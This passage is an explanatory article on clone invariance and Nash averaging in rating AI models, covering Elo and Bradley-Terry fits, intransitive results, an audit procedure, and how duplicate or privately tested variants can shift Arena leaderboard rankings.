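# Nash averaging and clone invariance in evaluating AI agents and language models

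## Ratings, leaderboards and what counts as a duplicate

A method of rating AI systems is clone-invariant if adding an exact copy of a rated system, or of a test, changes no existing rating and gives the copy the same rating as its original. Most methods lack this property, but Nash averaging, which is based on game theory, has it. Plain averages over benchmark problems lack it, as do the chess-style ratings used by Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the best-known public leaderboard for language models. Here, an *agent* is anything that receives a rating, such as a game-playing program or a language model, and a *task* is anything used to test an agent, such as a game, a benchmark problem or a prompt.

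*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Nash averaging, includes a table of three agents on three tasks that shows what goes wrong without clone invariance.

| | task 1 | task 2 | task 3 | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 |
| agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 |

Agent A leads and agent C comes last. Suppose the suite gains a fourth task, a minor variant of task 3, on which the agents score 77, 84 and 98, each one point away from that agent's score on task 3. A's average falls to 83.75 and B's to 84.75, while C's rises to 87.5, so the order reverses. The new task adds almost no information about the agents, but it doubles the weight of whatever skill task 3 measures, which C happens to be good at. That skill may deserve double weight, but nobody decided that it did. A reader who saw only the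 four-task table, with the last two columns under unrelated names, would have little reason to suspect that those tasks were near-duplicates.

### Two kinds of data

The table above contains agent-against-task data, with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and a measure of success in each cell, such as accuracy or a game score. The other kind is agent-against-agent data, where each cell holds the probability that the row agent beats the column agent, and the entries for A against B and B against A sum to one. Chess, Go and StarCraft produce this kind of data.

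When agents are evaluated against each other, each agent also serves as a test for the others. Copying an agent therefore duplicates a test for every other agent, so duplicate entrants can distort a head-to-head leaderboard in a way they could not distort an ordinary benchmark.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry

Head-to-head results usually reach the public as Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each agent has one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts who wins. If A has rating a and B has rating b, then

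P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Equal ratings predict 50%, and a lead of 200 points predicts about 76%. After each match the winner takes points from the loser in proportion to how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted probability)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a step size, traditionally 16 or 32. If K is 32, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss.

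The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use for paired comparisons of all kinds, has the same curve in different units. It gives each agent a score R and sets

P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

so the log-odds of A beating B equal R_A − R_B. Multiplying R by 400/ln 10, roughly 174, turns it into Elo points. What differs in practice is the fitting. Elo's rule processes matches one at a time, so the ratings depend somewhat on the order in which the matches arrive. A Bradley-Terry fit takes all the results together and finds the scores that make them most probable (maximum likelihood). Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo's rule is a step of gradient descent on the same objective, so the two can share the label "Elo-style".

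They also prove that once such a fit has converged on data where every pair counts equally, the sum of each agent's predicted win rates over all its opponents equals the sum of its actual win rates. Because only these totals have to match, many different patterns of results that share the same totals receive the same ratings. An opponent that appears twice in the list is counted twice in every total.

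The lost detail matters most when results are intransitive, meaning that they run in a circle. Balduzzi and colleagues found such a circle among real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used a value network beat a version that used a policy network 70% of the time. The policy-network version always beat a third program, Zen, and Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs, including these three, wrongly favoured the policy-network version over the value-network version and the value-network version over Zen. No set of ratings with one number per program could have got all three pairs right, because such ratings always rank the programs in a single order.

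### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in early 2026. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the site reveals their names after the visitor votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and visitors may submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Since May 2026 the ranking has also included votes from ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which the site converts into battles between two randomly sampled models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site corrects for two biases it found in those votes, including a preference for the answer on the left.

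The site has calculated its scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model since December 2023 (Michigan Engineering, *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, 2025). LMSYS (2024), the research group in which the site began, added terms to the model for what it called style control. The fit estimates how much answer length, headers, bold text and lists sway voters, and removes that influence from the scores.

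Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes to be listed. Public models mostly have an equal chance of appearing in a battle, but new and leading models appear more often, and the fit reweights the votes to correct for this. Companies may also test several variants of a model under anonymous labels before a release, a practice that has drawn criticism. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduces the open fitting code, a Python package that runs on the site's published vote data, so outsiders can refit the scores with a model removed or copied.

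Gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard are small. For the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, gives the first model in the overall text ranking 1525 points and the tenth 1494. On the Elo scale, a 31-point lead means the first model is expected to win about 54% of its battles with the tenth. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pair of models typically gets tens to hundreds of votes, which is few for distinguishing a 54% win rate from 50%.

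Arena therefore publishes a raw rank and a rank spread beside each score. The raw rank is the model's position by score, with no ties. The rank spread is the range of positions that the confidence intervals allow. The best position in that range is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own. In that October list, the second-placed model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 1507 points, give or take 8. Only the leader's interval lay wholly above Claude's, but the intervals of seven lower-ranked models also reached above 1499, the bottom of Claude's interval, so its rank spread ran from second place to at least ninth.

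### Games, mixed strategies and equilibrium

Clone-invariant methods take their central idea from game theory, and rock-paper-scissors illustrates nearly all of it. Two players choose simultaneously. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner gets 1 point, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss.

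A player who always picks rock soon meets an opponent who always picks paper. A player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities, but some mixtures can still be exploited. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round. Against someone who plays each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors all earn an average of exactly zero. When both players mix in thirds, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategies, possibly random, from which no player can gain by changing only their own.

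If we add a second rock, painted red, that behaves exactly like the first, paper's average over the four options rises to +0.25, because it beats two of them and loses to one, while scissors' average falls to −0.25. A leaderboard of averages would rank paper first. The equilibrium is essentially unchanged. A sensible player still plays one of the two rocks a third of the time, in any mix of colours, and every option still earns zero on average against that player.

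Evaluation data can define a game of the same kind. With head-to-head results, two imaginary players each pick an agent, and the payoff is how well one agent does against the other. With benchmark scores, one player picks an agent to get a high score, and the other picks a task to keep the score low. Nash averaging uses an equilibrium of this game to weight each opponent, or each task in a table like the one above.

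### What counts as a clone

Two agents or two tasks are exact clones if their results are identical in every comparison. Two programs that get the same results against every opponent are exact clones even if their code differs, and so are two tasks on which every agent scores the same, even if their subjects are unrelated. Agents with equal ratings are not necessarily clones. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo rating, but no two of them get the same results against every opponent.

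A near-duplicate is an agent or task whose results differ only slightly from another's, as the fourth task's do in the opening example. Leaderboards contain many likely near-duplicates. In July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 as two entrants, one for each effort setting. The October list has Claude Opus 4.6 in third place with 1504 points under a name ending in "high" and in seventh place with 1498 points under a name without that ending. Hays and colleagues mention successive snapshots from a single training run as another source.

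Noise also turns exact duplicates into near-duplicates for any method that uses only the votes. Hays and colleagues use "clone" to mean a second copy of the same model, and they cite an experiment in which identical copies on Arena ranked several places apart. Such copies would have identical results after infinitely many votes, but their recorded results differ after a few thousand.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest formal definition of clone invariance. It considers a game in which every strategy, meaning every agent or task that a player can pick, has a rating. A clone is an added strategy whose payoffs match those of an existing one against everything the other players can do. A rating method is clone-invariant if the clone and its original both get the rating that the original had before, and no other rating changes, including the ratings of the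 other players' strategies. The condition on other players' strategies matters to anyone who uses the same table to rate tasks as well as agents. In the three-task table, adding a second copy of agent A doesn't change any agent's average, but it raises the mean score on task 1 from 84.3 to 85.5, which makes the task look easier.

Balduzzi and colleagues put their formal condition on the weights instead. When an agent is copied, the original and the copy share the original's weight, and all other weights stay the same. Ratings computed with those weights therefore don't change either. The weights themselves would make a poor rating by the standard of Marris and colleagues, because an agent with nonzero weight would lose half of it when copied.

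### Clones in elections

Marris and colleagues remark in a footnote that voting theorists know clone invariance as the independence of clones criterion, which they credit to Tideman (1987). The two properties are related but different. For Tideman, a group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks a candidate from outside the group between them. Voters may disagree about the order within the group and have strong preferences about it. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding clones never changes whether the winner comes from the group. Plurality voting fails this test. If six of ten voters favour A and four favour B, A wins, but if a clone of A enters and splits A's supporters three and three, B wins with four votes.

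The table at the start shows how far apart the two notions of clone can be. Treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents by score. Tasks 1 and 2 rank them A, B, C, and task 3 ranks them C, B, A. A and B stand next to each other on all three ballots, so they are clones in Tideman's sense. Yet A outscores B by 8 points on task 2 and trails by 9 on task 3, and nobody comparing the two rows would take one agent for a copy of the other. (B and C are also clones by this test, which gives some idea of how wide it is when there are few candidates.)

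Independence of clones covers many more cases than exact copying does, but it guarantees less in each. It protects only the identity of the winner, up to a swap within the group of clones. A rule can satisfy it and still change the ratings, or reorder fourth and fifth place, when a clone enters.

It also protects only against duplicate candidates, not duplicate voters. In an election, duplicate voters should count, since two people with the same opinions have two votes. But when the voters are tasks, the same principle lets redundant tasks affect the result. With three tasks, A beats C by two to one, but adding a near-copy of task 3 makes them tie at two each.

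A method may be invariant to duplicate agents but not to duplicate tasks, or the reverse. If agents are rated by their average score over tasks, copying an agent doesn't change the other agents' ratings, but copying a task can. A clone-independent voting method with tasks as voters is also sensitive to copied tasks, though its guarantee for agents covers more than exact copies. Arena's Bradley-Terry fit has neither guarantee, because copies of a model change the mix of opponents that other models face, and repeated prompts change the mix of questions behind the votes. As Marris and colleagues point out, anyone can submit any prompt to the site any number of times, so many similar prompts that suit one model could raise its score even if the model is weaker overall.

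## Testing whether duplicates distort an Elo-style rating

Clones don't distort a Bradley-Terry rating if the model describes the win rates exactly and there are unlimited votes to fit it to. Scores that reproduce every pair's win rate also reproduce every agent's total wins, which are all the fit has to match. This is true whichever agents enter and however often each pair meets. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that the fit has only one solution as long as the matches link all the agents together. A second copy of an agent therefore gets the same score as the original, and the differences between the other scores don't change.

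Balduzzi and colleagues give an exact test for whether such scores exist. Every three agents must satisfy

log(p_AB/p_BA) + log(p_BC/p_CB) + log(p_CA/p_AC) = 0

where p_AB is the probability that A beats B. In other words, log-odds have to add up along a chain. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in both cases, so A must beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If A beats C 60% or 90% of the time instead, the condition fails, even though A is still the best of the three and C the worst.

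Real leaderboards differ from the harmless case in several ways. Votes are limited, so a developer can benefit from the luckiest of several copies. Repeated prompts change the win rates themselves. The log-odds also may not be additive, for instance when voters have different tastes. Only this last problem makes an exact clone of an agent harmful no matter how many votes are collected.

### A copy inside a cycle

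Balduzzi and colleagues give a small example in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Each agent's win rates against the other two add up to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so all three get a rating of 0. Now a second copy of C enters. A then faces two opponents that it loses to 90% of the time, while B faces two that it beats 90% of the time.

By symmetry, both copies of C stay at 0, while A falls to −x and B rises to +x. A's actual win rates against its three opponents add up to 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the predicted ones have to match:

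σ(−2x) + 2σ(−x) = 1.1, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The solution is x ≈ 0.414, which gives Elo ratings of about −72 for A and +72 for B. Balduzzi and colleagues print −63 and +63, but these don't satisfy their own condition because they give A a predicted total of 1.15. With the correct ratings, the model predicts that B beats A 70% of the time, although B actually wins only 10% of the time.

A third copy of C widens the shift to 120 points each way. As the number of copies grows, the shift approaches 382 points. At that limit, the predicted win rate of A against C equals the true 10%, and the match between A and B has almost no effect on the ratings.

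These figures weight every pair of entrants equally, so adding a second C doubles the weight of matches against C. If the organisers had instead split C's matches between the two names, A and B would have stayed at 0. Arena samples most public models equally, so adding a copy of a model there also gives matches against that model more weight.

Hamilton and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the log-odds fail to add up, at least two match schedules produce different final ratings from the same true win rates. Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect everybody. In the cycle above, if only A–B and B–C matches take place, A finishes 382 points above B, and B finishes 382 above C. If only B–C and C–A matches take place, B finishes first and A last. Entering copies also changes the schedule, but less drastically. The theorem implies that ratings in such cases depend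 on who plays whom, but not that every copy distorts them.

### Harm without a cycle

Duplicates can distort an Elo-style rating even when the results don't form a cycle. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With one copy of B, the fit predicts that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies, the prediction drops to about 62% (they report 63%). The fit still ranks the three agents correctly, but it misses most of A's advantage over C because nearly all the data now comes from close matches against B.

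Elo can also rank players in the wrong order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, study three-player games in which the first player beats both others at the same modest rate, while the second beats the third much more often. If the first player's edge is small enough, Elo ranks the second player highest.

Adding a copy of an agent can cause this failure where it was absent. Suppose X beats Y and Z 70% of the time each, and Y beats Z 95% of the time. When every pair counts equally, Elo ranks agents by the sum of their win rates against each opponent. X's total is 1.4 and Y's is 1.25, so X leads by 41 rating points. Adding a second copy of Z, the weakest agent, raises X's total to 2.1 and Y's to 2.2. Y then leads by 22 points, even though X still beats every other agent 70% of the time.

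### Splitting results into transitive and cyclic parts

A standard decomposition, which Balduzzi and colleagues take from combinatorial Hodge theory, shows how far a table of results is from the harmless case. It converts every win rate to log-odds, then averages each agent's row, counting a zero for the agent against itself, and uses the averages as scores. The differences between these scores are the transitive part of the table, and whatever remains in each cell after subtracting them is the cyclic part. For X, Y and Z, the result is as follows.

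| | log-odds | transitive part | cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.85 | −0.13 | 0.98 |
| Y over Z | 2.94 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| Z over X | −0.85 | −1.83 | 0.98 |

The remainder is a perfect cycle in which each agent has an advantage of 0.98 over the next, even though the wins contain no cycle. If the log-odds had been additive, the last column would have been zero.

That column also shows what a copy would do. Suppose there are n agents and agent k gets a copy. With scores that are row averages, the gap between agents i and j changes by

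(C_ik − C_jk) / (n + 1)

where C is the cyclic part. The transitive part drops out entirely. Copying Z therefore moves the gap between X and Y by (−0.98 − 0.98)/4 = −0.49, or 85 Elo points in Y's favour. The maximum-likelihood fit moved by 63. The two differ because the fit matches win rates and the averages use log-odds. They even disagree about the original leader, since the averages put Y slightly ahead from the start. When the cyclic part is zero, both methods give the same scores.

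For a single summary figure, Hamilton and colleagues propose

I = (1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the transitive part)

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They call a game predominantly transitive if I is below 1. For X, Y and Z it is 0.71, and one copy was still enough to change the leader. So a low value describes the table as a whole, and gives little assurance about two agents with close ratings.

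Measuring the cyclic part takes a lot of data. In simulations with three players, Hamilton and colleagues needed more than 1,000 games per pair before the index settled, though far fewer gave a rough indication. With 200 votes on each evenly matched pair, the standard error is about 25 Elo points for one pair's log-odds and about 43 for the sum around a triangle. A failure of additivity would have to be roughly twice that to stand out in any one triangle.

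Missing pairs make it harder still. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) points out that most pairs in most real datasets never played each other. The remainder then has two components, which *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) calls curl and harmonic. Curl is inconsistency within triangles. The harmonic component is inconsistency that appears only around longer loops, so a check of triangles alone would miss it.

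### Why multidimensional Elo doesn't solve the problem

If the trouble is that one number per agent can't represent a cycle, an obvious remedy is to use more numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues propose multidimensional Elo (mElo), which in its simplest form gives each agent a rating r and a point (u, v) in a plane:

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j + u_i v_j − v_i u_j)

The added term is positive when j lies anticlockwise from i around the origin and negative when j lies clockwise. Three agents spaced evenly around a circle form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

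The test used eight Go programs, including two AlphaGo versions and Zen, which form a cycle. The table gives the results for the three pairs in the cycle.

| | actual | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

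mElo is clearly better at predicting matches here, reducing the distance between predicted and actual win rates over all eight programs from 0.85 to 0.35.

Clones can still distort the rating r, as Lanctot and colleagues note. According to Bertrand and colleagues, mElo first sets r from each agent's log-odds against the field, as Elo in effect does, and then fits the points to what remains. In the 90% cycle, adding a copy of C moves A's rating from 0 to −95 and B's from 0 to +95. The points adjust to compensate, so every predicted win rate remains exactly right, but a leaderboard sorted by r would now put B first.

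Bertrand and colleagues drop the step that fixes r and fit only the pairs (u, v) in their disc decomposition. If the game is transitive, u/v gives each player's strength and v its consistency, meaning how reliably it beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. This correctly ranks X above Y. With three agents the fit is exact, so copies don't affect the ranking. With more agents, one pair per agent usually can't fit all the results exactly, and adding a copy can change which pairs fit best.

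When a fifth of the results in a collection of game tables were hidden, their method predicted them better on average than mElo did, with fewer parameters. They also applied it to human play. Elite online chess came out fully transitive once they kept only pairs with more than 80 games, but StarCraft II looked less transitive even with a 200-game cutoff. A fully transitive game need not be additive, so clones can still distort its Elo ratings, as with X, Y and Z.

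### How intransitive are results between language models?

Much of the evidence comes from language models used as judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared 20 models on the instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that scores each model by its win rate against one fixed baseline. For four sets of three models, they counted the instructions on which the judge gave inconsistent preferences, for example preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, this happened on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when all three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23%.

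Most of this cancelled out in the averages. After showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the models' overall win rates. They did find win rates that didn't add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires, which is enough for a clone to distort the ratings. The ranking also depended on the choice of baseline, with Llama-3-70B and Claude-3-Opus giving inconsistent orders. A full round robin with a Bradley-Terry fit agreed better with Chatbot Arena, raising the rank correlation from 95.0% to 96.4%. This method no longer relies on a single opponent, but its ratings still depend on which opponents take part.

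These judges are old by now, and better ones may be more consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that GPT-4o's labels were intransitive in 2% of triplets. But when its judges reasoned step by step before comparing two answers, they became both more accurate and more intransitive.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from human votes. It examines 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 of the 496 possible pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part was larger than sampling noise could explain, so no assignment of one score per model fits those votes. The sample is modest, with about 200 votes per pair and most pairs missing. It establishes that the cyclic part exists but doesn't show how many places a copy could move any model in the ranking.

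Xing also offers an explanation that doesn't require voters to have circular tastes. Some differences between answers are easy to notice and others take effort, so two pairs of models with the same gap in quality can produce majorities of very different sizes. If voters easily see that B is better than C but barely notice that A is better than C, a Bradley-Terry fit can rank B above A even when every majority is correct. This is the same pattern as with X, Y and Z.

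Voter bias doesn't always make ratings vulnerable to clones. Xing shows that if voters are equally attentive to every pair, a general preference for, say, concise answers adds a fixed amount to each model's score. The resulting ratings are a poor guide to quality, but the log-odds still add up, so clones don't distort them further. Correcting a leaderboard for style is therefore a separate task from protecting it against clones.

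### An audit procedure

Anyone with the votes and the fitting code, such as those Arena publishes, can measure the distortion directly.

1. Refit the votes with the site's own settings and check that the published ranking comes out. Then draw a few hundred bootstrap samples, each the same size as the original and drawn from it with replacement, and refit every one. The spread of the results is the sampling error.

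2. Copy an entrant. Duplicate all its votes under a new name, refit, and record how the other entrants' scores and ranks change. Do this for every entrant in turn, then with five or ten copies. It's important to duplicate the votes and not divide them, because giving half of an entrant's votes to a new name leaves its opponents' records as they were. If the fit weights votes by how often each model appears, recompute the weights after adding the copy.

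3. Copy a task. Duplicate all the votes on one prompt, or on a group of close variants, and refit. Scores can move here even if the Bradley-Terry model is exact for every single prompt, because the mix of prompts has changed. Some of that movement may be legitimate, so record it separately.

4. Remove a family of related models, such as all the snapshots and effort settings of one model, and refit. This tests the near-duplicates that are really on the leaderboard. Removing entrants also removes votes, so as a control, remove the same number of unrelated entrants with similar scores and vote counts.

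5. Compare each change with the sampling error. Within every bootstrap sample, fit the scores with and without the change and take the difference. Both fits use the same votes, so most of the noise cancels, and even a shift of two or three points may be clearly distinguishable from zero. Whether it matters is another question, which depends on the width of the published intervals.

6. Simulate votes from the scores in step 1, with the same number of votes per pair, and copy entrants in the simulated data too. Log-odds from a limited number of votes never add up exactly, so some movement will appear even though the Bradley-Terry model is true by construction. Only movement well beyond this level is evidence that the real win rates fail to add up.

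If refitting takes too much compute, the audit can start with the agents whose columns in the cyclic part contain the largest values, because copies of them would distort the ratings most. However, the audit can only copy existing agents, so it doesn't limit how much a new agent with an unusual pattern of results might distort the ratings.

Recording score changes as well as rank changes is useful because the effect of a score change on rank depends on how close the neighbouring scores are. Models near the top of Arena are often only a point or two apart, so a tiny shift is enough to swap two places. In a sparse part of the table, even a 20-point shift may leave the ranking unchanged.

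## Duplicate entrants on Chatbot Arena, and a rule that removes their advantage

In an audit that duplicates an entrant's votes, the copy gets the same score as the original. A real second copy collects its own votes, so its score differs slightly by chance. A developer who enters one model several times can therefore expect the luckiest copy to score above the model's true level, even if the Bradley-Terry model describes the voters perfectly. The developer can exploit this secretly, by testing several variants and publishing only the best score, or openly, by listing every copy and letting the best one take the highest place.

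### Private testing before Llama 4

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented companies secretly testing multiple models on Chatbot Arena. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 battles from the site, using a script that asked the anonymous models who they were. The site discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions didn't affect the ranking. The answers linked 64 unreleased models to ten companies. Meta had 27 of them on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta was testing another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks.

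These counts rely on the models' descriptions of themselves, which can be wrong, and another 14 models gave no usable answer. The counts also don't show how many of Meta's 27 variants, if any, were near-duplicates. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began to investigate after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer battles than models from larger companies.

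Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that the site had told only some developers about the option. LMArena rejected this conclusion in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, stating that the testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future version of the policy that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing text hadn't made this clear.

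### Two scores for one model

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, in Chatbot Arena without telling the site that they were identical. One copy scored 1069 (+19/−23) and the other 1052 (+21/−22). Four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies should finish about 12 points apart on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer with several copies can exploit the noise. At this level of noise, publishing the better of two identical copies gains about 6 points on average.

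The same team also entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The gap is a little over two standard errors, so luck alone is less likely to explain it, and voters probably preferred one variant to the other.

### How much the best of many variants gains

Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer that tests many variants and keeps the best. Their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary of findings, but at about 50 points for 20 variants in the detailed account. LMArena objected that a 100-point gain came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores and was unrelated to the site's data. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

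Much of this disagreement goes away once identical variants are separated from different ones. With identical variants, only the luck of the votes matters. Singh and colleagues show that after n votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about

347 / √n Elo points

which is 6.3 points at 3,000 votes. For the best of N copies they multiply this by √(2 ln N), and for 50 copies they get a gain of 17.7 points. That multiplier is an approximation that comes out too high at realistic values of N. The largest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, not 2.80, so the gain is about 14 points. LMArena's 11 is not far from that. The table gives the average gain for other cases, with exact multipliers.

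| identical copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

These gains are small compared with 100 points, but they matter on a leaderboard where 31 points can separate first place from tenth.

When the variants really differ, the gain is larger and mostly real. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, Singh and colleagues put the gain from choosing the best of 50 at about 56 points, while the exact multiplier gives 47. About 43 of those 47 points reflect how much more voters like the chosen variant than the average one, and only about 4 are luck. To gain 100 points from 10 variants, a developer would need variants whose scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points. This supports LMArena's argument that any substantial boost has to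 come from a better model.

A real improvement can still make the comparison between developers unfair. Singh and colleagues simulate two families of models, one slightly better on average than the other. The weaker family ranks higher when its developer tests several variants on Arena and publishes the winner, while its rival submits a single model without testing. A developer often has several final candidates that do well on different benchmarks, and it can learn from private testing which one voters prefer.

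The part of the gain that comes from luck shrinks after release, because new votes are as likely to be unlucky as lucky. If the site counts test votes and new votes equally, a 14-point lucky gain from 3,000 test votes falls to about 7 points after 3,000 new votes and to 3.5 after 9,000. Hays and colleagues point out that a site could remove the lucky part at once by leaving the private test votes out of the public ranking. Neither adding new votes nor leaving out the test votes affects the real part of the gain.

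Extra variants also bring a developer more of the prompts that visitors type, an advantage that no correction to the scores would remove. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To estimate how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They tested the copies against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts taken from the site. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena noted that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the result may not hold for human votes.

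### Rules on testing, retirement and ties

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to permanently publish the score of every variant tested and to limit how many variants each developer could test at once, for example to three. LMArena did neither, and continued to allow private testing and to publish results only for publicly available models.

It did announce a smaller change. Until then, the site had published a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Arena said that if more than 10 models had been in testing at the same time, it would mark such a score "provisional" until the model had another 2,000 votes after its release. For the highest-scoring of 11 identical copies, luck would add about 12 points to the score at the end of testing and about 6 when the label was removed.

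The site also retires models, which means it stops showing them in battles. Under the rule that Singh and colleagues quote, it could retire a model after 3,000 votes if two newer models existed in the same series, or if more than three companies offered better models at the same or a lower price. This limits how many near-duplicates from one series compete at once. But a retired model's old votes stay in the fit, so they still affect other models' scores.

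Retiring a model can also distort the ranking when the mix of prompts changes. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, the first common early on and the second common later. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D retired halfway through, the four models finished in a different order than when D stayed, partly because D had missed most of the tasks that suited it. On Chatbot Arena itself, 205 of 243 public models had almost no battles between early March and late April 2025, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

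Chatbot Arena used to give each model the best rank in what is now shown as its rank spread, so models with overlapping intervals could tie. Hays and colleagues note that the site no longer assigned ties by March 2026. Ties make small lucky gains less visible, but they don't remove the incentive to enter copies, because a lucky score also raises the model's interval and leaves fewer models significantly above it.

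Coordinated false voting can also move a public ranking, but that is a problem of site security and can occur without any duplicate entrants.

### Why copies help even when all of them are public

If the site published every variant's score, as Singh and colleagues propose, a developer could no longer hide the unlucky ones. But the luckiest variant would still hold the developer's highest place on the leaderboard. Hays and colleagues study this open form of duplication and do not analyze private testing.

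They assume that each developer has a fixed set of distinct models and decides how many copies of each to enter. Every pair of entrants gets the same number of votes, s. The votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so cycles and other departures from the model don't distort the ranking, which would be correct with unlimited votes.

Developers in this model care only about first place, but they can aim for it on many leaderboards. Besides the overall leaderboard, there might be one for open-weight models (models that anyone can download) or one for models below a certain price. Each developer assigns the leaderboards weights that add up to 1. Having several leaderboards explains why companies enter models that have no chance of beating their own flagships, as OpenAI did in 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models.

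An additional copy affects the developer's chances in two ways. The copy gets its own random set of votes and so has its own chance of finishing first, which can only help the developer. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. The second is the new-competitor effect. Votes from battles between the copy and the existing models change the existing models' fitted scores, which can help or harm the developer.

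Their main technical result is that the new-competitor effect is small on a large leaderboard with many votes. A new entrant changes the chance that any existing model finishes first by at most

C/√m + C_m/√s

where m is the number of models, C is a constant and C_m depends only on m. The value of the extra chance doesn't shrink in this way as long as the contest stays open.

Theorem 3.2 in their paper gives conditions under which entering another copy of a model increases the developer's expected payoff. The model must be competitive on a set of leaderboards worth at least ε in total to the developer. This means that on each of those leaderboards, the model has at least a probability δ of finishing first, and the probability that none of the developer's models finishes first is also at least δ. These requirements exclude models with no chance of winning and developers who are already sure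 to win. For any positive ε and δ, the result holds once there are enough models and enough votes per pair.

The theorem concerns contests that are still undecided after the votes are in, so it doesn't imply that collecting more votes makes copying more attractive. If the best model is truly better than the rest, enough votes will make its victory nearly certain, and then no model meets the condition on δ. The theorem also doesn't give the number of votes or models needed, or the size of a developer's gain.

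A simple example from Hays and colleagues shows that the gain can be very large. Suppose n developers each have one model, all equally good, and one of them enters k copies. There are now k + n − 1 entrants with equal chances, so the developer's chance of finishing first is

k / (k + n − 1)

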